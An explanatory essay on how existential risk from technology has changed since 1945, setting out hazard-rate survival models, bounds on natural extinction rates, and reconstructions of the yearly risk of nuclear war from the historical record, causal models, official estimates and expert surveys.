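# How existential risk from technology has changed since 1945, and the models used to project it

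## What has to be estimated: yearly risk, cumulative risk and the level before 1945

Existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For almost all of human history, its only sources were natural, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. That changed in July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. The United States and the Soviet Union then built arsenals so large that a war might end civilisation, and researchers have since added engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence to the technologies that might do so. In a small literature, mostly published since 2000, researchers have tried to estimate how large the risk has been since 1945 and whether it will grow steadily, accelerate or eventually fall.

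An estimate of existential risk depends on the evidence used to make it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, counted the 1945 test as the first man-made existential risk because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom includes it because people then had to act on what they knew and could not be sure. His later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, makes this idea explicit by treating the probability as the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would hold on the available evidence. In a series of yearly figures, "the risk in 1945" can therefore mean either what a well-informed person should have believed in 1945 or what a historian should believe now about 1945. For ignition of the atmosphere, the first probability is above zero and the second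 is zero.

### Existential and global catastrophe

A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation worldwide, but people can recover from it. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. At today's population, the first war would leave roughly 80 million people, and it would be a global catastrophe if their descendants rebuilt. The second war would be an existential catastrophe. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys everything that might have come later.

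Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but not the only one. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. She also lists a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people may therefore count as an existential catastrophe or not, depending on what the survivors achieve over the following centuries.

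That creates a measurement problem that extinction alone would not. Greaves points out that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain it was permanent. Congress avoided the difficulty by defining the term more narrowly. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, existential risk covers only human extinction, and a collapse without recovery counts as a global catastrophic risk, a category for events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Two forecasters who give different figures for "existential risk" may therefore disagree about how likely the same events are, or may only have different events in mind.

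### From a yearly rate to a chance of survival

The basic quantity is the hazard rate, *h*, which is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Medical statisticians use the same quantity for deaths and relapses, and the same mathematics applies here.

Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that humanity has avoided catastrophe up to time *t*, with *S*(0) = 1. Over a short interval d*t*, the chance of catastrophe for a humanity that is still there is *h*(*t*) d*t*, so the survival probability shrinks by that fraction of itself:

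d*S* = −*h*(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*

Dividing by *S* gives d(ln *S*) = −*h*(*t*) d*t*. Adding up both sides from 0 to *T* gives ln *S*(*T*) = −∫*h* d*t*, and therefore

*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫*h*(*t*) d*t*), with the integral running from 0 to *T*.

Cumulative risk is the integral of the hazard over time, or the area under the hazard curve. When it is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe. For example, a hazard of 0.1% a year for a century gives a cumulative risk of 0.1 and a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. But cumulative risk can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) interpret it as the expected number of events if the event could repeat. A cumulative risk of 2 leaves a survival chance of e⁻², about 13.5%.

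Forecasters rarely state a hazard rate. They usually give a probability *x* of catastrophe by some year. To convert that into a constant yearly rate, set exp(−*h* × years) equal to 1 − *x* and solve:

*h* = −ln(1 − *x*) / years

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord published an estimate of 1 in 6 for existential risk over a century. The survival chance is then 5/6, and dividing −ln(5/6), or 0.1823, by 100 gives a yearly risk of 0.18%, about 1 in 550. Dividing 1/6 directly by 100 gives 0.17%, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut becomes less accurate as the probability rises. A 50% chance over a century corresponds to 0.69% a year, but plain division gives 0.50%. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the risk for this century at 10–20%, which converts to 0.11–0.22% a year if spread over a full hundred years.

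Every such conversion depends on the number of years from the date of the forecast to the end of the period it covers. The same 1 in 6 over the period from 2020 to 2100 would imply 0.23% a year. The converted rate is also an average, so two forecasters who give the same total risk get the same yearly rate, even if one expects the danger next year and calm afterwards while the other expects nothing for fifty years and then great danger.

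### Four paths for the hazard rate

An average doesn't show how the hazard changes over time, so a projection has to specify a path. The simplest is a constant hazard. Under exponential growth, the hazard rises by a constant percentage each year and becomes very large, but stays finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the hazard gets larger, so the formula becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. On the last path, the hazard rises and then falls.

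The table compares them, each starting from a hazard of 0.1% a year. The numbers are not based on evidence. They are illustrative, and let a reader check how shape alone affects survival.

| Path of the hazard, *t* in years | Survival to year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 0 |
| Exponential: 0.1% × e^(0.02*t*) | 92% | 73% | 7% | 0 |
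| Hyperbolic: 0.1% × 150/(150 − *t*) | 94% | 85% | 0 | 0, reached at year 150 |
| Rise then fall: as the exponential to year 50, then falling at the same 2% rate | 92% | 84% | 81% | 80% |

Only the last path leaves any chance of surviving indefinitely. The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author state the general rule: Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that long-run survival is possible if and only if cumulative risk is finite. A constant hazard fails the test however small it is, because a fixed amount added every year grows without limit. At 0.18% a year humanity would have an even chance of lasting 380 years. The exponential path fails sooner. On the hyperbolic path in the table cumulative risk is 0.15 × ln(150/(150 − *t*)), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches 150, so the survival chance reaches zero on a definite date. (Some hyperbolic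 formulas rise so late and so steeply that the area up to the singularity stays finite. With the square root of 150/(150 − *t*) in place of the ratio, cumulative risk at year 150 would be only 0.3. Such a formula gives no hazard at all for the years afterwards, so it cannot deliver long-run survival either.)

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep the total area under its curve, the cumulative risk, finite. An example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner shows why. They take a hazard equal to (1 + *t*)^(*k*−2), where a higher *k* means that dangerous technology advances faster against a fixed improvement in safety. For *k* below 1, the area is 1/(1 − *k*), which is finite. Setting *k* = 0.5 gives a cumulative risk of 2 and the 13.5% survival chance given above. For *k* = 1.5, the hazard still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the area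 is infinite and the probability of survival is zero. Halving the hazard every fifty years would be more than fast enough, but a decline in proportion to 1/*t* would be too slow.

The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a lasting low level if humanity gets through the present period. If that low level is constant, the hypothesis strictly speaking fails the test, which covers an infinite future. But a hazard of one in a million a year would give a 37% chance of lasting another million years, and few people would call that doomed. To deal with this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave natural hazards out of their sum. "Survival" in their model means escaping human-made catastrophes, and a humanity that does so eventually succumbs to a natural one.

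In the table, the exponential and the rise-then-fall paths are identical for the first fifty years. Someone at year 50 who knew the exact hazard for every year so far could not tell from it whether the long-run chance of survival was 80% or zero. A reason to expect the hazard to start falling has to come from a theory of what drives it or of how societies respond to it.

### The natural baseline

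The level of risk before 1945 is the only part of this history with a long record. Nobody can estimate the natural rate of human extinction by counting cases, and adding up the known hazards would leave out the unknown ones. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by using how long humans have survived.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Fossils from Ethiopia put anatomically modern humans at about 200,000 years ago. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about e^(−13.8), or one in a million, which makes so high a rate very hard to believe. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would be e^(−2.3), or one in ten, which is unlikely but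 not absurd. The paper's two main results are therefore that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Doubling the length of the record would halve both bounds.

| Record of survival | Rate at which survival had a 1-in-10 chance | Rate at which it had a 1-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 |
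| 315,000 years (modern humans, Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figure of 1 in 870,000 meets only the weaker of the two standards of proof. At the standard behind "almost certainly", two million years of *Homo* give 1 in 140,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote the 1 in 870,000 figure without mentioning that it uses the weaker standard. The figure also concerns the survival of a lineage, several of whose species, including *Homo erectus*, died out. The word "probably" interprets a one-in-ten likelihood, which translates into 90% confidence only for someone who began by thinking all rates equally plausible.

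Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bounds with other evidence that has little to do with human survival. The highest estimate they cite for the median extinction rate of mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is far below both bounds from modern humans but a little above the 1-in-870,000 figure, which is another reason to be cautious about that figure. Asteroids of 5 km or more hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. One recent estimate is that volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres recur every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the loosest bound would allow for extinction. But most such eruptions evidently do not threaten the species. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago,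 and archaeologists have found human communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it. They also argue that the bounds are unlikely to be biased much by the fact that only survivors are around to count the years.

The three best-known upper bounds on natural extinction risk are 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01% over a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 implies a yearly hazard at least 26 times the natural one under the most cautious bound, and about 1,600 times under the most optimistic. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the natural bounds cover only extinction and Ord's estimate covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

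### Why the bound stops at 1945

None of this limits the risk from nuclear weapons or anything else invented since. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over the period of the record, and surviving 200,000 years without nuclear weapons doesn't show how dangerous it is to have them. The record still offers a partial check on risks that combine natural and modern causes. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for an attack and retaliate, or modern travel could carry a natural disease much further than before. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of ending humanity must hold that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, or by 870 on the most optimistic bound.

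Adding the recent years to the long record does not help either. The 81 years from 1945 to 2026 make up 0.04% of 200,000. Even a hazard of 1% a year would have added only 0.81 to cumulative risk over those years, as much as a natural rate of 1 in 250,000 adds over the whole existence of the species. Applying the same method to the 81 years alone gives a bound of 2.3/81, or 2.8% a year, at which survival had a one-in-ten chance. The one-in-a-million bound is 17% a year. Hardly anyone has proposed an existential hazard that high. At Ord's 0.18% a year, humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026, compared with more than 99% at the natural baseline alone. Its survival is therefore very weak evidence for the natural baseline over Ord's rate.

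The analyst therefore has to estimate the rate of an event that has never happened, and then project that rate forward. With no series of catastrophes to fit, the estimate has to come from related things that did leave a record, and from the judgement of people who have studied them. Projecting the rate requires choosing a path for it. Survival so far is almost no help in choosing, because if 1945 is year 0 in the first table, all four paths give humanity a chance of between 82% and 92% of reaching 2026.

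## Reconstructing the risk from nuclear war since 1945

Nuclear war was the first man-made route to existential catastrophe, and people have had longer to study it than any other. Yet when Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) reviewed the literature in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, they found only nine studies from seven decades that modelled or quantified the probability. The available estimates are based on the absence of a nuclear war so far, models of how one might begin, the opinions of officials and their advisers, and surveys.

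Most of these figures convert to yearly rates, but the rates are for different events. Some cover any use of a nuclear weapon in combat, while others cover only a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Some survey questions concern a single weapon that kills more than 1,000 people, and others concern a war that kills a tenth of humanity. None of these events is necessarily an existential catastrophe, so the chance that a nuclear war would become one needs a separate estimate.

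### Eight decades without a nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. A two-sided nuclear war became possible in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, so by 2026 there had been 77 years in which one could have happened. We can bound the annual risk with the same method used for the natural extinction rate. Rejecting any rate that would give less than a 5% chance of 77 years without such a war leaves an upper bound of −ln(0.05)/77, or 3.9% a year.

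The bound depends on the starting date. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, counted from 1975, when they assume today's American and Russian warning systems came into use. This gave them 37 years and a bound of 8%. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman starts around 1960 in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), because he thinks earlier arsenals were too small for deterrence in the modern sense. His date would give 4.5% today. Barrett and colleagues conceded that many readers would find even 8% too high to be a useful check on a model, and 3.9% is not much more useful. At 3.9% a year, a child born today would have about a 95% chance of seeing a nuclear war by the age of 77.

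The absence of nuclear war since 1949 also can't show whether the annual risk has risen or fallen. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting through 77 years without a war is e^(−0.77), or 46%. The chance is the same if the risk fell in a straight line from 2% in 1949 to zero in 2026, or rose from zero to 2%, because the cumulative risk is the same. Splitting the record into shorter periods loosens the upper limit on the annual risk. The 42 years from 1949 to 1991 allow a rate of up to 7.1%, and the 35 years since then allow up to 8.6%, only because the second period is shorter.

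Forecasters disagree about which past events to count when estimating the risk from nuclear war. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Most of those who discussed a base rate put it at zero, since the bombings of 1945 were far too small to qualify. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons, which gives one or two events in the 77 years to 2022, or 1.3% to 2.6% a year. Some then excluded the Second World War as an outlier, which brought the rate back to zero. One team said these choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

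The record of conventional wars is much longer. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether chance could explain the shortage of very large wars since 1945. He used the sizes and starting dates of wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build models in which the underlying risk never changes. The histories these models generated quite often included a period as violent as that of the two world wars and another as quiet as the decades after them. He calculated that the quiet would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend.

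Clauset's result removes the simplest argument that the risk of a large war fell after 1945, which is that great powers used to fight each other and have stopped. It doesn't show that the risk stayed the same, because a real fall might be too small to detect in so short a period.

### Chains of events that could lead to war

Some of the steps that lead to an event may have occurred even if the event itself never has. Hellman (2021), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, gives the example of Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crash until July 2000. Its tyres failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures pierced a fuel tank. In the crash, a tyre burst on runway debris, a fuel tank ruptured, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft came down. Engineers could have counted how often the first two steps had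 already occurred and used the records of other aircraft to estimate the likelihood of the rest.

Hellman had applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence in 2008. He considered only one way for a war to start, a crisis over Cuba, and multiplied four numbers.

| Step | Basis | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could set off a Cuban crisis | 3 events in 50 years | 6% a year | 6% a year |
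| It becomes a major crisis | 1 of the 3 did | 1/3 | 2% a year |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Views of participants in 1962 | 10–50% | 0.2–1% a year |
| The use grows into full-scale war | Hellman's judgement | 10–50% | 0.02–0.5% a year |

The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Whether the last two belong on the list is debatable, but three events in 50 years, multiplied by the one in three that led to a crisis, is one crisis in 50 years, and adding or removing harmless events does not change this result. Because the rate is based on a single crisis, its standard 95% limits are wide, from 0.05% to 11% a year. Hellman considered only 1% to 4% as alternatives.

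Hellman calls 0.02–0.5% a year a lower bound because he left out every other way for a war to begin. The range is a lower bound only if his inputs are not too high. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the odds of war in 1962 at about 1%. Using Bundy's figure in the third row lowers the final result to 0.002–0.01% a year.

Hellman discounted Bundy's estimate because neither Bundy nor anyone else in the White House knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. They also gave little thought to the possibility, which turned out to be true, that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. This is a good argument that the White House underestimated the danger, but it doesn't provide a number to replace Bundy's.

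In the 2021 chapter, Hellman gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of around 1% a year for the risk of nuclear war from all causes. He believes the risk varied enormously in the past, but he uses a constant rate because nobody can say when the next bad period will come. That is defensible for a forecast, but his estimate doesn't show how the risk has changed over time.

Barrett and colleagues modelled only inadvertent war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire back. In the American system of the 1970s and 1980s, a warning from one set of sensors led to a "missile display conference" of the operators. If a second set of sensors confirmed it, the operators called a "threat assessment conference". Only a high-confidence warning would lead to a "missile attack conference" with the president, who would have minutes to decide. Each year from 1977 to 1983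 had between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two assessment conferences. The public record contains no American attack conference. The nearest equivalent was in Russia in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket resembled a missile launched from a submarine.

They combined these counts with Hellman's estimate of how often crises occur, varied every uncertain input, and ran the model 10,000 times. The mean risk was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the mean risk came from false alarms outside a crisis. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

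The width of that interval is more informative than its middle, and Barrett and colleagues say much the same. The least certain step is whether leaders would launch after a convincing false alarm. Barrett and colleagues first treat every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on the cases in which nobody launched. After *n* such cases, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). With one alarm, like that of 1995, it is one in three, and very little of that figure comes from evidence about presidents. At an earlier stage of the model, the same method has an odd side effect. If early-warning systems had produced fewer false alarms, there would be fewer harmless cases to update on, so the estimated danger of each alarm would rise and cancel part of the benefit.

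Barrett and colleagues point out that their 0.9% is close to Hellman's 1%. This is weak confirmation, because they borrowed his crisis rate and he was estimating every kind of nuclear war. The model also does not describe change over time. The American command stopped publishing its false-alarm counts in the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues applied the 1977–1983 counts to the whole period up to 2012.

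### Counting near misses

If the rate of nuclear war cannot be estimated, one could try plotting the number of near misses in each decade instead. Baum and colleagues assembled perhaps the largest collection, 60 incidents since 1945, and matched them to 14 scenarios. These include scenarios in which a government intends to strike first, after a crisis or during a conventional war, and others in which it wrongly believes that it is retaliating. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren 2013), an earlier analysis, covered three routes to nuclear war (a crisis, an accident or misperception, and escalation from conventional war) but left out others, such as a deranged leader or a surprise attack in peacetime.

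Baum and colleagues declined to give a probability of nuclear war. To do so, they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree about that. Some think many incidents came very close, while others think none has since 1945.

Estimates of how close an incident came to nuclear use can vary widely depending on which account is believed. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By one account, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. By another account, Arkhipov calmed Savitsky down, but Savitsky never came close to firing. Hellman thinks 25% is a reasonable probability that the torpedo would have gone off, given that one of the two officers wanted to use it. A reader who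 believes the second account would put the probability close to zero.

Without such judgements, we learn no more about the risk from counting incidents than from counting years without nuclear war. Suppose there were 60 near misses in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018, and none led to war. The rate of near misses is then 60/73, or 0.82 a year. By the 5% rule, the chance that each leads to war is at most about 3/60, or 5%. Multiplying the two gives an upper limit of about 4.1% a year, which is 3/73 because the 60 cancels out. Finding another 60 incidents would double the rate of near misses and halve the limit on the chance that each leads to war, leaving the limit on the annual risk unchanged.

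A count of close calls by decade would also reflect what governments have chosen to release. Americans first learned about the battlefield weapons in 1992 and the nuclear torpedoes in 2002, forty years after the crisis. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that any list of close calls will stay incomplete and biased while the records are classified. He would use a fuller list only to set a lower bound on past risk. If documents take decades to come out, recent decades will look calmer than they were. Published counts of false alarms also ended in the 1980s, which would produce an apparent decline just when many people expect a real one.

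### Judgements by people who were there

In the most famous estimate in the subject, President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The quotation comes from a 1965 book by his adviser Theodore Sorensen, and Hellman describes it as a later estimate by Kennedy, so it isn't quite a judgement made at the time. Kennedy also did not specify what kind of war he meant. He may have meant fighting between American and Soviet forces, the first use of a nuclear weapon, or full-scale nuclear war.

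The Cuban crisis's share of the nuclear risk since 1945 depends heavily on whether Kennedy was right. His estimate of between one in three and even corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.41 to 0.69 in a few weeks. If the rest of the period from 1945 to 2026 carried a hazard of 0.24% a year, the rate implied by a recent expert survey described below, that adds 0.19, and the crisis accounts for roughly 70–80% of the total. With Bundy's estimate of 1%, it accounts for 5%, and the history of nuclear risk has no clear shape. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably held more than a tenth of the risk of the 66 years to 2021.

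A series of estimates from inside the American government would be a better guide, and *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), a two-page compilation signed only "ajj", appears to provide one. It gives 10% a year at the beginning of the Cold War, 0.5–2% in the 1960s and 1970s, and 0.1% in the 1980s, which would be a hundredfold fall in thirty years. However, the sources in its footnotes are very mixed.

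| Yearly rate | Origin according to the footnotes |
|---|---|
| 10% | A 1953 journal article on war damage insurance by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND |
| 1.05% | Kennedy's "one out of three", spread by the compiler over 1953–1991 |
| 1% | A consensus at RAND in the early 1960s |
| 0.5% (median), 1% (mean) | The Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1970 |
| 1% (median), 2% (mean) | The Office of Civil Defense, 1970 |
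| 0.1% or less | A 1983 guide from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 0.03–0.3% | The Defense Science Board, 2007 |

An economist published the 10% figure in an academic journal, and the compiler adds that it rested on assumptions suited to years of heightened danger. The 1970 figures come from a 1972 report, *The Case for Civil Defense*. Two official bodies gave estimates in the same year that differed by a factor of two. The last row, which does not date from the 1980s, is the compiler's inference from a statement that nuclear war was 10 to 100 times less likely than nuclear terrorism, which had an estimated probability of 30% over ten years.

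The apparent fall from around 1% in 1970 to 0.1% in 1983 comes from comparing estimates by different authors. FEMA may have had good reasons for its number, but that number isn't evidence that the early 1980s were ten times safer than 1970. Barrett and colleagues treat late 1983 as a time of unusually high tension. The Soviet Union had just shot down a Korean airliner, and a NATO exercise called Able Archer coincided with raised Soviet alert levels. RAND reported in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

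The later figures in the same compilation don't continue the decline. It derives 0.24% a year from Coast Guard risk assessments of 2006 and 2008, and it quotes the insurance market Lloyd's at 0.11% in 2018. Former defence secretary William Perry put the risk at around 1%. James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces, gave 1% for an ordinary year. For 2017, when the United States and North Korea were threatening each other, he gave 10%, the same as the figure for 1953.

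Hellman went further during the war in Ukraine. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette about once every fifteen years and was now pulling the trigger once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the annual risk rises from 1.2% to 17%. At 17% a year, the world would have only about an even chance of avoiding nuclear war for four years, so the figure is best read as a warning from someone who had long argued that the danger was too high.

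### What surveys have found

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of nuclear risk so far. They asked 110 nuclear specialists, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public the same question, which was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among the public. Over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045, these convert to 0.24%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year.

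Participants took the task seriously. The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words. But most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the conflicts in question would take place.

Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys, which look like a time series until one reads the questions.

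| Year | Respondents | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% or 6.8% | 0.2–0.5% |
| 2022 | 13 nuclear experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
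| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

(For 2015, the text and the table of Williams and colleagues disagree about both the median and the period, hence the range.)

The high figure for 2005 mostly reflects the risk of terrorism. According to Barrett and colleagues, 79% of the respondents expected terrorists to carry out the attack, which leaves roughly 0.5% a year for governments. The experts' estimate appears to double from 2022 to 2024, but the threshold also fell from about 800 million deaths to 10 million, which alone could explain the increase.

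Superforecasters' yearly rate is 0.05% in both surveys, one of which asked about a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity and the other about one that kills 10 million people. Any war that meets the first threshold also meets the second, so the second event must be at least as likely, and one would expect it to be considerably more likely. Either superforecasters believe that almost any nuclear war that kills 10 million people would kill hundreds of millions, or the 2022 and 2024 panels held different views, or forecasters don't properly account for the size of the event when they estimate such small probabilities. The last possibility is the most worrying because it would affect every row of the table.

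Surveys are more useful when experts also say what would change their forecasts. In 2024, the median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. This implies that about half of the 5% risk of catastrophe comes from scenarios with an invasion (0.25 × 10% = 2.5%), though this is a rough estimate because medians of separate answers need not be consistent with each other. The median expert also gave a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and NATO, which they thought would triple the risk, and thought an Iranian bomb would increase it by half. These increases are far smaller than the fourteenfold rise that Hellman saw in 2022 and the rise that Kennedy's odds imply for 1962.

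### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

Blast and fallout could kill hundreds of millions of people, but most of humanity would be far from any target. Nuclear winter is therefore the main way a nuclear war could cause extinction. Soot from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, which cools the surface and causes harvests to fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Hellman cites studies in which a war between India and Pakistan, which have about 300 weapons between them, kills up to a billion people this way.

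Participants in the 2022 tournament disputed most of the links in that chain. Nobody has tested the climate models against a real nuclear war. Modellers test them against volcanic eruptions instead, but soot from a burning city may behave differently. The results also depend on the number and type of weapons, where they explode, and the season. Some forecasters thought that a regional war could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global one would. Several distrusted the research because many of its authors had campaigned for arms control, although one team admitted that frightening results might equally have prompted the campaigning.

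To cause extinction, a nuclear war would have to kill nearly everyone, including people on remote Pacific islands and in the Arctic, but a war between the great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere. The tournament question counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The median probability of this by 2100 was 0.55% among nuclear experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. Dividing these figures by each group's probability of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, 8% and 4%, implies that such a war would have about a 7% chance of ending in extinction for the experts and 2% for the superforecasters. The experts' estimate is twice the superforecasters' for the war and more than seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the likelihood of conflict.

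Averaged over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' extinction forecast comes to 1 in 14,000 a year and the superforecasters' to 1 in 105,000. These happen to be close to the bounds on natural extinction risk, 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 87,000 a year. If the superforecasters are right, nuclear weapons may have added less to the yearly risk of extinction than natural causes could already pose.

The forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 also contain a path over time, which comes out by converting each stretch separately.

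| Median forecast, as a yearly rate | To 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity killed, nuclear experts | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| A tenth of humanity killed, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Extinction, nuclear experts | 0.0025% | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0013% |

Both groups expected the rate of catastrophic nuclear war to hold steady or decline a little. But they expected the rate of nuclear extinction to rise, with the experts' rate more than tripling and the superforecasters' rising tenfold. Perhaps they expected future arsenals to be deadlier, since both groups forecast slightly more nuclear-armed states and the superforecasters also expected more warheads. But with only 13 experts, and probabilities as low as one in 100,000, the rise may just come from people picking round numbers, so it would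 be rash to fit a growth curve to it.

Extinction forecasts leave out wars that people survive but civilisation never recovers from, so the existential risk should be higher than the extinction risk. But Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe through nuclear war in the century to 2120 at 0.1%, which is below the experts' figure for extinction alone. Other estimates that the Forecasting Research Institute collected, for slightly different outcomes over about a century, range from 0.005% to 1.58%, a more than 300-fold difference. Ord's 0.1% is also a small part of his total existential risk of 1 in 6. If he is right, the chance of nuclear war could have risen or fallen several times over since 1945 without much effect on that total.

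Nuclear weapons made up most of the man-made risk in the past, and one can only estimate that risk by multiplying the yearly chance of a major nuclear war by the chance that such a war would have led to extinction. If the yearly chance of war was 1%, and 2–7% of such wars would have led to extinction, the risk of extinction was between about 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,400 a year. Using the superforecasters' 0.05% as the yearly chance of war lowers the risk to about 1 in 100,000. Neither calculation accounts for changes in the size of arsenals, which were much smaller in 1950 and much larger in 1980 than they are now.

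### The record by period

Two changes in the record hold whichever author one picks, while the rest of the table is weaker evidence. First, danger rose in October 1962, since even Bundy's estimate of 1% in a few weeks is a high rate compared with most estimates for a whole year. Second, the number of warheads fell steeply after the Cold War, and by 2020 the United States had about 14% as many as in 1970. This reduction probably did more to limit the damage of a war than to make one less likely.

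| Period | Estimated chance of nuclear war per year | What rose | What fell | What cannot be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1959 | 10% (Hirshleifer, 1953) | Arsenals and the number of nuclear-armed states | Nothing that anyone measured | Whether 10% describes these years or only their worst moments |
| 1960–1979 | 0.5–2%; for the 1962 crisis alone, 1% (Bundy) to 50% (Kennedy) | Danger in 1962; Soviet arsenals | Tension after the crisis, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline | How close 1962 came to war, and so most of the total since 1945 |
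| 1980–1991 | 0.1% or less (FEMA); 0.9% for inadvertent war alone (Barrett and colleagues) | Tension around 1983 | Tension at the end of the Cold War | The frequency of false alarms after the mid-1980s |
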